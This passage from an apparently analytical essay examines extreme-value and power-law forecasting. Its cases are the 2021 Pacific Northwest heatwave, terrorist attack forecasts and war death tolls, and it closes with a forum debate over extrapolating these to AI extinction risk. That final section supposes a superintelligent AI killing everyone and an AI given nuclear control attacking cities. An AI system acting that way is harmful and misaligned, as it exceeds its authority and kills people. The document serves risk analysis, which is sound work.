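Philip and colleagues combined observations with climate models and estimated that the heatwave was about 2°C hotter than an equally rare event would have been in the late nineteenth century, and that human-caused warming made it at least 150 times more likely. But their fitted limit already allowed for warming and was still 4.2°C too low, so a steady upward shift of the whole distribution can't fully explain the heatwave.

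A short record probably contributed, because fits to short records tend to put the upper limit too low, as Patel and Schneider found. But a longer record might not have helped here as much as on the Ahr. The temperature series for New Westminster, near Vancouver, goes back to 1875 with some gaps, and its highest value before 2021 was 37.6°C, compared with 41.4°C that June. *Explaining the unexplainable* (Zhang, Risser and colleagues, 2023) cites a tree-ring study that found no precedent in the last thousand years for the region's 2021 summer temperatures. This evidence is indirect, because tree rings don't record the temperature of a single afternoon, but it gives no sign of a forgotten earlier event.

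The heatwave may also have been an ordinary kind of event and simply very bad luck. The heat covered about 1.5% of the world's land, so there is room for roughly sixty separate areas of that size. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance every year, a heatwave this rare should strike somewhere about every fifteen years, as Philip and colleagues point out. Researchers will then study the place where it struck. However, the 1-in-1,000 estimate comes from the fit that included 2021. Their alternative fit gives 1 in 10,000, or one such event somewhere on Earth about every 170 years, which would make the heatwave much more surprising.

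The remaining possibility is that several conditions combined in a way not represented in the earlier yearly maxima. A strong ridge of high pressure sat over the region within days of the summer solstice, when sunlight is near its peak. Condensation over the Pacific had warmed air that later sank, and this sinking air and winds from inland added heat and kept cool sea air away. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) notes that past heatwaves had similar ingredients, but that several of these ingredients were exceptionally strong in 2021. Philip and colleagues found the pressure pattern itself fairly typical, since about 1% of earlier June and July days had a very similar one. They left open whether dry soil or other feedbacks had amplified the heat enough to place this heatwave in a different population of events, for which the earlier maxima would be a poor guide.

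According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier study by Bercos-Hickey and colleagues found that a GEV fitted the data acceptably at most stations without 2021, but failed the test of fit at many stations once 2021 was added. They took this to mean that the 2021 values came from a different distribution, but a single very rare draw from the same distribution would also spoil the fit, so the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

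### What better methods would have shown

Nearby weather stations have similar climates, so analysts can estimate their parameters together. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 438 stations in the northwestern United States, using only yearly summer maxima from 1950 to 2020. When they fitted each station separately with greenhouse gases as the only covariate, the 2021 temperature exceeded the estimated limit at 38% of stations. Adding drought, urban growth and the El Niño cycle cut this to 28%. Making the parameters vary smoothly from place to place cut it to 10.3%. The share fell to 3.4% when they also accounted for one heatwave hitting many stations at once, which means the stations' maxima are not independent.

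Even at those last stations, the 2021 temperature lay within the 95% uncertainty range for the limit. But the researchers already knew their model had to accommodate the 2021 heatwave, and some of their choices greatly affected the results. Without the covariate for urban growth, the final share was 9.4% instead of 3.4%. The drought covariate also used summer 2021 conditions, which a forecaster would have had to predict.

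*Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves* (Risser, 2024) describes a broader test at 7,992 stations around the world. It held back 1,541 yearly maxima that were extraordinarily high for their station, fitted four similar models to the remaining data, and checked whether the estimated limit had at least a 90% probability of being above each held-back temperature. Models fitted separately to each station with one covariate passed this check for 16.2% of the temperatures. Adding more covariates lowered the figure to 11.8%, because a single station has too little data to estimate so many effects. The full spatial model passed for 85.7%.

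This is good evidence that limits from single stations are usually too low. It is weaker evidence that the spatial limits are right, because a test using only extreme readings favours any method that sets high limits, and a model with no limit would always pass. Risser found that the simplest single-station model fitted the ordinary years best, so an analyst who chose a model by its fit to past data would have picked one of those that did worst on the extremes.

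Pooling more stations reduces the random error, but as *Regional Pooling in Extreme Event Attribution Studies* (2023) points out, it can bias the result if some of the added places have a different climate. Another way to get more data is the threshold method. Smith and Weissman mention a study by Clarkson and colleagues in which this method removed the conflict between the fitted limit and the 2021 heatwave, but they are "somewhat skeptical" that it would do so in general.

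Simulated weather can produce events that no station has recorded. Zhang and colleagues describe work by McKinnon and Simpson, who searched a large set of climate simulations for places where temperatures vary much as they do in the Pacific Northwest. The simulations contained departures from the average as large as those of 2021, but only about once in 100,000 years. Such a search could have shown beforehand that the event was possible, though a planner might well have ignored something that rare. Forecast centres predicted the extreme temperatures several days ahead. Their models apply the laws of physics to the current state of the atmosphere, so they don't need a similar day in the record.

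### Fitted limits and physical limits

A fitted limit depends heavily on the data. Maximum likelihood has to put the limit above every value in the data, because a lower limit would make a year that happened impossible. How far above depends on the estimate of ξ. For the regional average, the limit was only 1.5°C above the old record. Some engineers still use such limits for planning. *Statistics of Temperature Extremes and Implications for Electrical Power Infrastructure* (2026) uses the fitted limit to indicate the worst heat that French power equipment could face, although it also estimates the limit's uncertainty.

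*Extending the blended generalized extreme value distribution* (2024) proposes a modified GEV without a sharp upper limit for cases where ξ is negative. This avoids treating a hotter day as impossible, but the data still contain little evidence about how unlikely such a day is.

*An upper bound for extreme temperatures over midlatitude land* (Zhang and Boos, 2023) derives a temperature limit from physics instead. Air near the ground can keep heating up only while it is too heavy to rise through the air above. Once it has enough energy, from its heat and moisture together, it rises and forms clouds, and rain cools the ground, ending the heatwave. The highest possible surface temperature therefore depends on the elevation of the ground and the temperature about 5.5 kilometres up. The limit is highest when the surface air is completely dry, because all its energy is then heat.

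Each degree of warming at that height typically raises the surface limit by about 1.9 degrees. On the hottest day in 2021, the air there was 2.2°C warmer than on the region's previous record day in 2006, which raised the limit by 4.5°C. The surface temperature was 5°C higher. So the heatwave, which was impossible under the fitted GEV, followed much the same physical rule as milder ones. But the theory gives no single maximum for all time because it takes the temperature aloft as given. A planner would still need to know how warm that air could become.

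Nicolas and Hotz (2026) have since revised the argument in *Dry and moist convective upper bounds for near-surface temperatures*. They show that completely dry surface air would start to rise, without forming clouds, at a lower temperature than Zhang and Boos had calculated. The true limit should therefore be lower, yet some recorded temperatures exceed it. On one July day in 2014, the temperature near Elko, Nevada, was about 4°C above this limit. Nicolas and Hotz traced such cases to arid regions where air from the ground mixes unusually high into the atmosphere and a very hot layer forms near the surface. A physical limit can also be wrong, but its assumptions are explicit, so researchers can find out which one failed and where.

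If the estimated ξ for a series of AI-enabled incidents were negative, the upper limit on their size would come only from the statistical fit. No known mechanism limits the size of such incidents the way rising air limits the temperature of a heatwave, apart from remote limits such as the number of people alive. The estimated maximum would mostly reflect which incidents had happened before the analyst collected the data.

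## Terrorist attacks and a forecast for 2012 to 2021

Terrorist attacks resemble many AI-enabled incidents more closely than floods or heatwaves do, because people cause both on purpose and change their methods when defences improve. Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used forty years of attacks to estimate the chance of another one as deadly as 9/11 somewhere in the world between 2012 and 2021. That decade is over, so there is a rare chance to check an extrapolation against its outcome.

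### The chance of an attack as large as 9/11

Clauset and Woodard first used all the other attacks between 1968 and 2007 to estimate how likely it had been that at least one attack in that period would be as deadly as the 2001 attack on New York. Their main source, the RAND-MIPT database, lists 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide. It records 2,749 deaths in the attack on New York. The next-deadliest attack, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, killed about 500 people. Before 1998 the database covered mainly international attacks, in which attacker and target came from different countries, and the thirty years from 1968 to 1997 contribute only 12% of the events.

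The researchers used the threshold method and fitted only the 994 attacks that killed at least 10 people. An automatic procedure picked 10 as the threshold above which a power law matched the data most closely. The exponent they report, 2.4, is for the density, so α is about 1.4 and ξ is about 0.7. Under this fit, attacks ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare, and the variance is infinite.

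By a quick estimate from these figures, an attack that kills at least 10 people has a probability of (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600, of killing at least 2,749. Among 994 such attacks, the chance of at least one that large is 32%.

That calculation treats the exponent as known exactly. To allow for error in it, Clauset and Woodard used a bootstrap, which imitates the effect of chance by resampling the data:

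1. Take 9/11 out of the record, so that it can't influence the estimate of its own probability.
2. Draw attacks at random from the rest, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new list is as long as the old one.
3. Fit the tail model to the attacks on the new list that killed at least 10 people.
4. Calculate the chance, under the fitted model, that at least one of that many attacks kills 2,749 people or more.
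5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 10,000 lists. The average of the results is the estimate, and the middle 90% of them form the uncertainty interval.

The power law gave an estimate of 30%, with an interval from 20% to 41%. Choosing a new threshold for every list raised the estimate to 35% and widened the interval to 18% to 67%.

Two other curves, the log-normal and the stretched exponential, fitted about as well, and statistical tests could not separate the three. Both eventually fall faster than any power law as the death toll rises. The log-normal, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, gave 11%, and the stretched exponential gave 19%. Clauset and Woodard therefore put the chance at 11–35% and concluded that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier. Leaving the Pacific Northwest heatwave out of the fit made that heatwave appear impossible, but the tail for terrorist attacks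 was so heavy that an attack more than five times as deadly as any other on record still looked fairly likely.

The range of 11–35% covers only four fits to one database. The estimate from the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database (GTD) was 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%. Fitting each type of weapon separately gave 56%.

### Three assumptions about the number of attacks

For the forecast, Clauset and Woodard put 9/11 back into the data. They also needed the number of deadly attacks in the coming decade, which was hard to predict from recent years. The yearly count had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. So they tried three scenarios: about 400 deadly attacks a year, as in 1998–2002; about 2,000, as in 2007; and an increase to 10,000.

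| Tail model (threshold of 10 deaths) | Chance for 1968–2007 | 2012–2021, 400 attacks a year | 2012–2021, 2,000 a year | 2012–2021, 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

The assumed number of attacks changes the forecast much more than the choice among these three models does. Because a probability can't go above 100%, it is clearer to compare the expected number of 9/11-sized attacks. This is −ln(1 − p), where p is the chance of at least one. Switching from the log-normal to the power law multiplies the expected number by a little under 3 in every scenario. Going from 400 attacks a year to 10,000 multiplies it by about 23 under either model.

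The scenarios vary only the number of attacks and keep the distribution of their sizes fixed. The data gave some support for this, because the share of deadly attacks that killed at least 10 people stayed near 8% while the yearly count rose twentyfold. But the sizes of past attacks don't indicate how many attacks there will be.

Clauset and Woodard assume stationarity, though they call it "foolish" to believe that a social process is stationary in any strong sense, and they expect technology, population and politics to change the sizes of attacks in the long run. They defend the assumption by arguing that local conflicts are roughly independent of one another, so a steady global pattern can emerge from them, much as a country's birth rate is steady even though individual conceptions are irregular. They also point out that the record contains only attacks that happened. The estimates therefore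 assume that governments will keep preventing attacks about as well as they did in the past.

### What other statisticians objected to

The *Annals of Applied Statistics* published the study with six comments, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. George Mohler (2013) agreed that the main uncertainty came from the number of attacks, and tried to reduce it. In Mohler's model, the attack rate drifts up and down but tends to return to a long-run average. Fitted to GTD attacks with at least 10 deaths from 1980 to 2011, the model predicted between 1,000 and 3,000 more such attacks in 2012–2021. The scenario with 2,000 deadly attacks a year implies about 1,650 such attacks, so Mohler considered it the most likely of the three.

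Mohler also doubted that attacks with different weapons belong in one distribution. With α at 1.4, there is a 5% chance that the deadliest of 994 attacks kills more than about 12,000 people, and a 1% chance that it kills more than 37,000. An attack with knives or guns seems unlikely to kill that many. The database lists 9/11 under "other" weapons, and the original study estimated only a 6% chance of an attack of that size for this category alone.

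The most damaging criticism is that the estimate depends heavily on the threshold. Brian Reich and Michael Porter (2013) fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the same data, again without 9/11. With a threshold of 10 deaths, ξ was 0.56 and the chance of a 9/11-sized attack over the period was 9%. With a threshold of 50, ξ fell to 0.34 and the chance to 1%. With a threshold of 100, ξ was slightly negative and the chance was close to zero. Similarly, Mohler found that for attacks with explosives, allowing the curve to bend at 80 deaths lowered the estimate from 37% to about 4%. The threshold can therefore matter as much as the number of attacks, but the three forecast models don't show this because they all start at 10 deaths.

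Reich and Porter compare this to using thunderstorms to predict tropical storms, and ask whether the 853 attacks that killed more than 10 people are comparable to 9/11. About 88% of those attacks killed 50 people or fewer, so these smaller attacks largely determine the slope of the fitted curve.

In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard reply that flexible curves with high thresholds can easily overfit, since only 33 attacks remain above 100 deaths. Each threshold also leaves a different sample, and statisticians have no agreed way to compare models fitted to different samples. Clauset and Woodard give the power law some priority because it is the only candidate with published mechanisms that could produce it, though they add that researchers still debate them.

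The concern about overfitting is fair, since at the threshold of 100 the 90% interval for ξ runs from −0.45 to 0.25, which is too wide to establish that the tail is light. But a simple model protects only against random error. If attacks that kill hundreds follow a different pattern from attacks that kill a dozen, more data on the smaller attacks will only narrow the interval around a wrong estimate. The data can't show whether they do, and the proposed mechanisms are still in dispute.

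Several other comments dealt with stationarity. Jeff Gill (2013) argued that the record combines different eras of terrorism. For example, attacks by home-grown groups in Western Europe had declined sharply, while India had become a major target. Gentry White (2013) used the assassination of US presidents to show how badly past frequencies can mislead. A forecaster in 1864 would have expected none in the next forty years, but there were three. By 1902, a forecaster would have expected about five in the twentieth century, but there was one. Frederic Schoenberg (2013) added that forecasts of terrorism, unlike forecasts of floods, may come true or fail because people read them and act on them.

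The uncertainty intervals may also be too narrow. Qiurong Cui, Karl Rohe and Zhengjun Zhang (2013) ran the bootstrap on artificial data for which they knew the true probability. In two of their six set-ups, intervals that should have contained that probability 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time. The rejoinder responds only briefly to the doubts about independence, noting that the method could incorporate correlations between attacks if researchers understood them better.

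### A GEV for the deadliest days

Hamid Mohtadi and Antu Murshid (2009) had already applied the block-maximum method to terrorism in *The risk of catastrophic terrorism*, partly to help insurers, who based their prices on imagined worst cases. They added up the deaths from terrorist attacks worldwide for each day from January 1968 to January 2006, kept the deadliest day of each half-year, and fitted a GEV distribution to these maxima.

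Unlike Clauset and Woodard, they assumed from the start that the risk changes over time, because terrorists adapt. A stationary GEV fitted poorly, and letting the location parameter rise over time improved the fit significantly. Some versions also included a sudden change in 1979, when rebels seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca and an attack in the data first killed more than 100 people. In one of these, ξ jumped from 0.01 before the change to 1.40 after it.

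The estimates of ξ depended on whether the stationary GEV was fitted to the death tolls or to their logarithms. The fit to the death tolls gave a ξ of 0.99, a tail so heavy that the mean is barely finite. The fit to the logarithms gave a ξ of −0.22, and its parameters imply a ceiling of about 12,000 deaths in a day. Mohtadi and Murshid suppose that the truth lies between the two.

Across all the researchers' models, the yearly chance of a day with at least 1,000 deaths ranged from 0 to 24%, and that of a day with at least 10,000 from 0 to 6%. If the yearly chance of a day with at least 1,000 deaths stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such day would be 0 to 94%. The researchers nevertheless chose 5,000 to 10,000 deaths in one day as their "credible worst-case scenario".

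Mohtadi and Murshid also collected 450 chemical, biological and radiological incidents. Counting injuries as well as deaths, they estimated that conventional weapons were twice as likely as these to cause 1,000 casualties in a day, but less than half as likely to cause 10,000. A rare type of attack with a heavier tail could therefore account for most of the largest events but few of the smaller ones. They consider these estimates very uncertain. They had no data on nuclear attacks, and they acknowledge that their method's best forecast for such attacks is therefore zero.

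### What happened

No attack between 2012 and 2021 killed as many people as 9/11. The deadliest attack of that decade in Statista's *Deadliest terrorist attacks worldwide from 1970 to January 2024* was in Tikrit, Iraq, where the Islamic State (ISIL) killed 1,700 people in 2014. In their chapter *Analyzing Catastrophic Terrorist Events with Applications to the Food Industry*, Mohtadi and Murshid (2007) correctly predicted an attack with 1,000 deaths within ten years and none on the scale of 9/11 any time soon.

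Even the size of the largest attack depends on definitions, and the yearly maximum for 2014 is either 670 or 1,700 depending on which are used. The US State Department named the killing of 670 prisoners in Mosul as the deadliest attack of that year, according to the news site CounterVortex. Our World in Data's *Number of terrorist attacks* (2023) lists falling outside legitimate warfare as one of the GTD's criteria, but an event can qualify without meeting it if it meets the others. A massacre during a civil war may therefore appear in one count and not in another.

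The number of attacks rose well above the middle scenario. The table's GTD totals come from USA Today (2019) for 2014 and from Wikipedia for the later years. START, the research centre that runs the database, confirms in its *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020) that attacks peaked in 2014. The totals include attacks that killed nobody. About 39% of attacks in the GTD up to 2007 were deadly, and the last column applies that share to the totals to give a rough estimate of deadly attacks.

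| Year | All attacks | Deaths | Deadly attacks (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 16,903 | 44,490 | 6,600 |
| 2015 | 14,965 | 38,853 | 5,800 |
| 2016 | 13,587 | 34,871 | 5,300 |
| 2017 | 10,900 | 26,445 | 4,300 |
| 2018 | 9,600 | 22,980 | 3,700 |
| 2019 | 8,473 | 20,309 | 3,300 |

These six years alone had about 29,000 deadly attacks. The middle scenario assumed 20,000 for the whole decade, and the highest assumed 100,000. The comparison is rough because the forecast used the RAND-MIPT database, which counts fewer events than the GTD. Still, the true number for the decade probably lay between those two scenarios, for which the three models give chances from 19% to 94%.

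With 29,000 deadly attacks, the power law implies roughly a 59% chance of at least one as large as 9/11, and the log-normal a 27% chance. No such attack occurred. That outcome had a probability of 41% under the power law and 73% under the log-normal, which favours the log-normal by a factor of less than two. Even a model that gave such an attack no chance, as Reich and Porter's nearly did at its highest threshold, would be favoured over the power law by a factor of only about two and a half. Better prevention might also have contributed to the outcome, which would make it even weaker evidence about the tail.

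At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the power law predicts about 0.6 attacks of this size per decade and the log-normal about 0.2. If conditions stayed the same, an analyst who counted only these attacks would need more than a century, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct model.

Conditions changed within two years. Shafaq News' *The outcome of terrorism in 2014* (2015) reports State Department figures in which attacks rose by 35% from 2013 to 2014, while the number that killed more than 100 people rose from two to twenty. If attacks were independent and their sizes followed the same distribution in both years, the chance of two or fewer of those 22 falling in 2013 would be less than 1 in 1,000. The attacks were probably not independent, since ISIL carried out three of the decade's five deadliest attacks in Iraq in 2014, after seizing territory there. But that also counts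 against the forecast's assumptions, because a single new organisation changed both the number of attacks and the share that were very deadly. A fit to the attacks of 1968–2007 could not have included that organisation.

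## Deaths in war and the extrapolation to AI catastrophe

The record of wars between states covers almost two centuries, far longer than the record of terrorist attacks. Despite the longer record, it is hard to distinguish a real change in the process behind wars from luck, because war deaths have an even heavier tail than deaths from terrorism. Some analysts have nevertheless extrapolated from past wars to human extinction, and one has applied the same reasoning to AI.

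### Wars between states since 1823

In the 1940s the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed a stationary model of war, in which new wars begin at random with the same probability every year and their death tolls follow a power law that does not change over time. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tests this model on the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. The data come from the Correlates of War project, which counts only battle deaths and includes only wars with at least 1,000 of them. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the deadliest, the Second World War, caused 16,634,907 battle deaths.

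A power law was a good fit to the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths. Clauset reports an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07 for the density, so α is about 0.53 and ξ is about 1.9. Under this fit, a war with at least 7,061 deaths has a 30% chance of reaching ten times that number. The equivalent chance for terrorist attacks, where α was 1.4, was 4%. Because α for wars is below 1, the fitted distribution has an infinite mean.

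*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) uses an analogy with height to explain why a long run of small wars can look like a trend. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with the real average of 1.7 metres, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past them in random order would see long runs of tiny people and might conclude that Americans were shrinking.

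The supposed trend is the "long peace" after 1945. Clauset defined large wars as the deadliest quarter of wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see how unusual this is, Clauset kept the starting years of all 95 wars, gave each war a death toll drawn at random from the real ones, and repeated this many times. In 62% of the simulated histories, some period of 64 years had five large wars or fewer.

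That figure is the chance of a quiet period anywhere in the record. The chance of five or fewer large wars in 1940–2003 specifically is much lower, about one in seven if they kept beginning at their average rate for the whole record. This is the fairer test for anyone who had independent reasons, such as nuclear weapons or the United Nations, to expect a change around 1945, but a result with a one-in-seven chance is still weak evidence of that change.

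Clauset then extended the simulations into the future, assuming that real large wars would continue at the slower postwar rate. That rate would have to last another 100 to 140 years before 95% of the simulated histories had more large wars than the real one. Even if no large war had happened after 2003, the difference would have become significant only a few decades earlier.

Clauset concludes only that any change was not dramatic. Alliances, trade and democracy may have made war less likely without yet changing the counts enough to detect. The apparent stability is puzzling because populations, weapons and the number of states have all changed enormously. One possible explanation is that peace among European powers coincided with more wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. The global record would then look stationary even though the risk had changed in every region.

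### Searching for a change

In a blog post for the University of Oslo, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort reached a more hopeful conclusion from the same 95 wars. He let α change once and searched for the date that best separated the wars before it from the wars after it. That date was February 1965, when the Vietnam War entered a new phase. Above the threshold, α was 0.45 for the 37 earlier wars and 0.93 for the 14 later ones. The probability of a difference this large by chance alone would be 0.007.

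That probability would be right for a date chosen in advance, but the search had picked 1965 because the contrast was greatest there. Hjort also ran two checks for a change at any date. One found nothing significant, and the other, which was better at detecting this kind of change, gave a probability of 0.06. With the earlier α, a war above the threshold has about a 1 in 33 chance of becoming as deadly as the Second World War. With the later α, the chance is about 1 in 1,300, or roughly forty times lower, and nearly two centuries of data aren't enough to tell whether that drop happened.

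Heavy tails also make the usual tests for a change unreliable. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, explain that many of these tests look for a shift in the mean or variance. One enormous war can dominate both, and neither is finite under a power law this heavy. They instead used a method that compares the whole distribution of war sizes before and after each possible date, with extra weight on the tail. After checking the method on simulated power-law data, they applied it to the real data, which also included civil and colonial wars, and found changes in the early to mid-nineteenth century, around the two world wars, and near the end of the Cold War. If they are right, a single curve fitted to the whole record mixes several periods with different risks.

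Fagan and colleagues also show how much depends on what counts as a war death. The Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China is commonly said to have killed about 20 million people. The Correlates of War data list about 111,000 battle deaths for it, because they cover only the phase that involved another state, not the earlier fighting.

### World population as an upper limit

An infinite mean can't be literally true, because no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, developed a way to fit a heavy tail that respects this limit. They collected 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 soldiers and civilians, and proceeded as follows:

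1. Scale each death toll to the world population of 2015, which was 7.2 billion. The Second World War's 73 million deaths become 228 million, and the 13 million of China's An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century become about 390 million.
2. Remove the upper limit by transforming each scaled toll Y into Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)], where H is the world population and L is a lower threshold of 145,000. This barely affects any toll far below H. The Second World War moves from 228 million to 231 million, but a war that killed 99% of humanity would move to about 33 billion.
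3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the values of Z above the threshold. The estimate of ξ was 1.59, with a standard error of 0.13, so α is about 0.63.
4. Reverse the transformation and calculate the mean of Y, which is now finite.

The result, which Cirillo and Taleb call the shadow mean, was 36.9 million deaths per conflict above the threshold, about twice the ordinary average of 17.7 million. The ordinary average is lower because it includes only wars that have happened. By a rough calculation from the fitted parameters, more than half of the shadow mean comes from wars that would kill a larger share of humanity than any war on record. The highest recorded share was 19%, in China's Three Kingdoms wars.

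Capping deaths at the world's population makes the mean finite but does little to rule out near-extinction. Under the fitted curve, about 7 in 10,000 conflicts above the threshold would kill at least 99% of the world's population. Without the cap, the figure would be 18 in 10,000.

Historians disagree widely about old death tolls, and estimates for the An Lushan rebellion run from 8 to 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb replaced each toll with a random value between its lowest and highest estimates, and their estimate of ξ hardly changed. It also stayed above 1 in more than 99% of trials that left out up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold. These checks test how sensitive the estimate is to errors in the record, but they can't show whether future wars will follow the same distribution.

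Like Clauset, they see no proof of a trend toward peace. Wars with at least 5 million unscaled deaths came 93 years apart on average, at very irregular intervals, so sixty years without one is weak evidence of a change. But Clauset objects to scaling by population, because it assumes that war deaths rise in proportion to population. Scaling also makes old wars look larger, which can make war appear to decline.

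### From the largest war to human extinction

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to battle deaths in the book *Only the Dead*. According to *How bad could a war get?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by Stephen Clare and Rani Martin, the fit implies that any given war has a 1 in 200 chance of being at least twice as deadly as the Second World War and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. If a new war begins every two years, the chance of at least one such war by 2100 is about 18% for the first threshold and 1.2% for the second.

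Clauset's fit gives almost the same result. The share of wars above the threshold is 51/95, and multiplying it by (8 billion/7,061)^(−0.53) gives 3.3 in 10,000. But the same formula gives 2.3 in 10,000 for a war with at least 16 billion deaths, twice the number of people alive. Most of the calculated extinction risk therefore comes from wars that could not happen. An analyst has to decide whether to count them as extinctions or treat them as a sign that the curve bends downward before that point, and the data contain no wars of that size to guide the choice.

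Clare and Martin reviewed seven analyses that fitted power laws to war deaths. Only two had tried other distributions, and both found alternatives that also fitted well. Theory might help where data are lacking. Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky, for example, suggested that the public turns against a war as more people are drawn in, and that huge wars become too complex to manage. Clare and Martin were not fully convinced. They think weapons technology probably limited wars in the nineteenth century, but nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and military AI may have removed that limit.

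Clauset had also extrapolated beyond the record, to a war with a billion battle deaths, and found a median wait of 1,339 years. In the Nautilus interview *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he warned against treating such figures as predictions. If the same rules had always applied, a war that size should probably have happened already. But it was impossible for most of history, because fewer than a billion people were alive, so the rules must have changed at least once.

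Vasco Grilo, another writer on the forum, thinks power laws greatly exaggerate the risk of extinction. Losses cannot exceed 100% of the population, so Grilo expects the tail of the distribution to fall faster near that limit. *Can a war cause human extinction?* fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of the years from 1816 to 2014, ranked by the share of humanity that died as combatants. A second analysis used estimates of all conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000 and fitted power laws to smaller and smaller sets of the deadliest years.

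| Method | Yearly probability of extinction through war |
|---|---|
| Clare's estimate, from Braumoeller's power law | 0.012% |
| Grilo, power law, worst tenth of years since 1816 | 0.012% |
| Grilo, generalized Pareto, same years | 0 |
| Grilo, median of the 100 best-fitting distributions, same years | 0.000000000006% |
| Grilo, mean of the same 100 distributions | 0.13% |
| Grilo, power law, deadliest 48% of years since 1400 | About 0.01% |
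| Grilo, power law, deadliest 32 years since 1400 | 0.0000000009% |

The last two rows use the same data and the same type of curve. They differ because the fitted tail becomes much steeper as the threshold rises, with α increasing from about 1 to 4 or 5. Grilo prefers the higher threshold because the points above it are closer to extinction, and considers 32 points enough.

The data give good reason to doubt that. The deadliest years fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, around the time of the Thirty Years' War, so the 32 points may represent only a few separate events. The death tolls also depend on a correction for missing deaths. Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, estimated that they include only 3–5% of the true deaths in 1400 and about 10% by the 1700s, but called this not much better than a wild guess. Grilo therefore multiplied the seventeenth-century tolls by roughly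 ten or more. Without the correction, the deadliest years are those of the two world wars.

Clare accepted that the original estimate was too high, perhaps by a factor of ten, but objected that Grilo's preferred figure, the median in the table, amounts to one extinction in about 16 trillion years. Clare thought such a small number was a sign that the method had gone wrong, given the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, advancing biotechnology and several tense rivalries between major powers. Clare also doubted that all wars since 1816 came from one distribution, since a war on the scale of the Second World War needed modern weapons and a connected world.

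Grilo replied that the figure was a starting point, to be adjusted for things like weapons technology, and that it could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Grilo also argued that intuition is a poor guide to tiny probabilities. Clare's estimate would be right only if a war that killed at least a tenth of humanity in one year had roughly a 15% chance of killing everyone. Grilo found that chance far too high, while Clare found it high but not absurd.

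Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, questioned the use of the median. If each distribution might be the true one, the overall probability is their average, weighted by how plausible each is. A single distribution with a weight of 1% and a yearly risk of 1% would make the overall yearly risk at least 0.01%, even if all the others gave zero. Grilo answered that the average lets a few extreme models outweigh all the low estimates. Some of those models are hard to believe. In the second analysis, Grilo points out that a yearly risk of 5% would have made it almost impossible for humanity to survive from 1400 to 2000. That is a good reason to give such models very little weight, but not to take the median. Greenblatt and Clare have the stronger case, because the chance that the whole approach is mistaken is far greater than 1 in 16 trillion.

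The method also fails when the record contains nothing close to the event of interest. One commenter suggested applying it to asteroid deaths over the past 200 years, which would make an impact that killed a billion people look practically impossible. Grilo agreed that extrapolation becomes less reliable the further the event is from the record, but noted that the worst year of war had killed about 0.3% of humanity. Extinction would be about 330 times worse than that year, but at least ten million times worse than any recent asteroid impact.

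### Carrying the method to AI

Another commenter asked whether the same method, applied to past deaths from machines such as cars and factory equipment, would show that AI can't cause extinction. Grilo agreed that this would be a mistake, because cars are too different from advanced AI, and suggested looking at how species have gone extinct instead. In a different discussion, however, Grilo used the record of war deaths to challenge an estimate of AI risk.

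A forum member named Michael had given some rough probabilities, including a 30% chance that AI causes human extinction and perhaps a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years. Grilo multiplied these to get a 6% chance of extinction within the decade. The power laws that Clare and Martin reviewed had an average exponent of 1.60, which Grilo took to mean that a disaster has a 10^(−1.60), or 2.5%, chance of becoming ten times as large. A 6% chance of extinction would then require a 239% chance of a disaster killing at least a tenth of humanity, which is impossible.

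This calculation is wrong because Clare and Martin quote exponents of the density, which makes the tail exponent α 0.60. The chance of growing tenfold is then 25%, and Grilo's division gives a 24% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity, which is high but possible. Since several disasters could happen in the same decade, comparing expected numbers of events is safer, as with the terrorism forecast. The table shows how many AI disasters of each size the 6% would imply over ten years.

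| Share of humanity killed, at least | Expected number with α = 1.60 | Expected number with α = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 98 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 3,900 | 3.9 |

Grilo's argument still holds after the correction, but it is weaker. Anyone who believes both the 6% and a power law like the one for wars should expect about four AI disasters within ten years, each killing at least 8 million people. Most people would find that hard to accept, so they would have to give up either the 6% or the power law.

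Michael gave up the power law because the view Michael considered most likely was that superintelligent AI kills either everyone or no one. Power laws may suit a mixture of many kinds of events, but they need not describe this particular kind. Michael put the chance of extinction at 6%, far above the roughly 1 in 1,000 chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity within ten years. A toll of that size might result if, for example, a country gave an AI control of its nuclear weapons and the AI attacked a number of cities.

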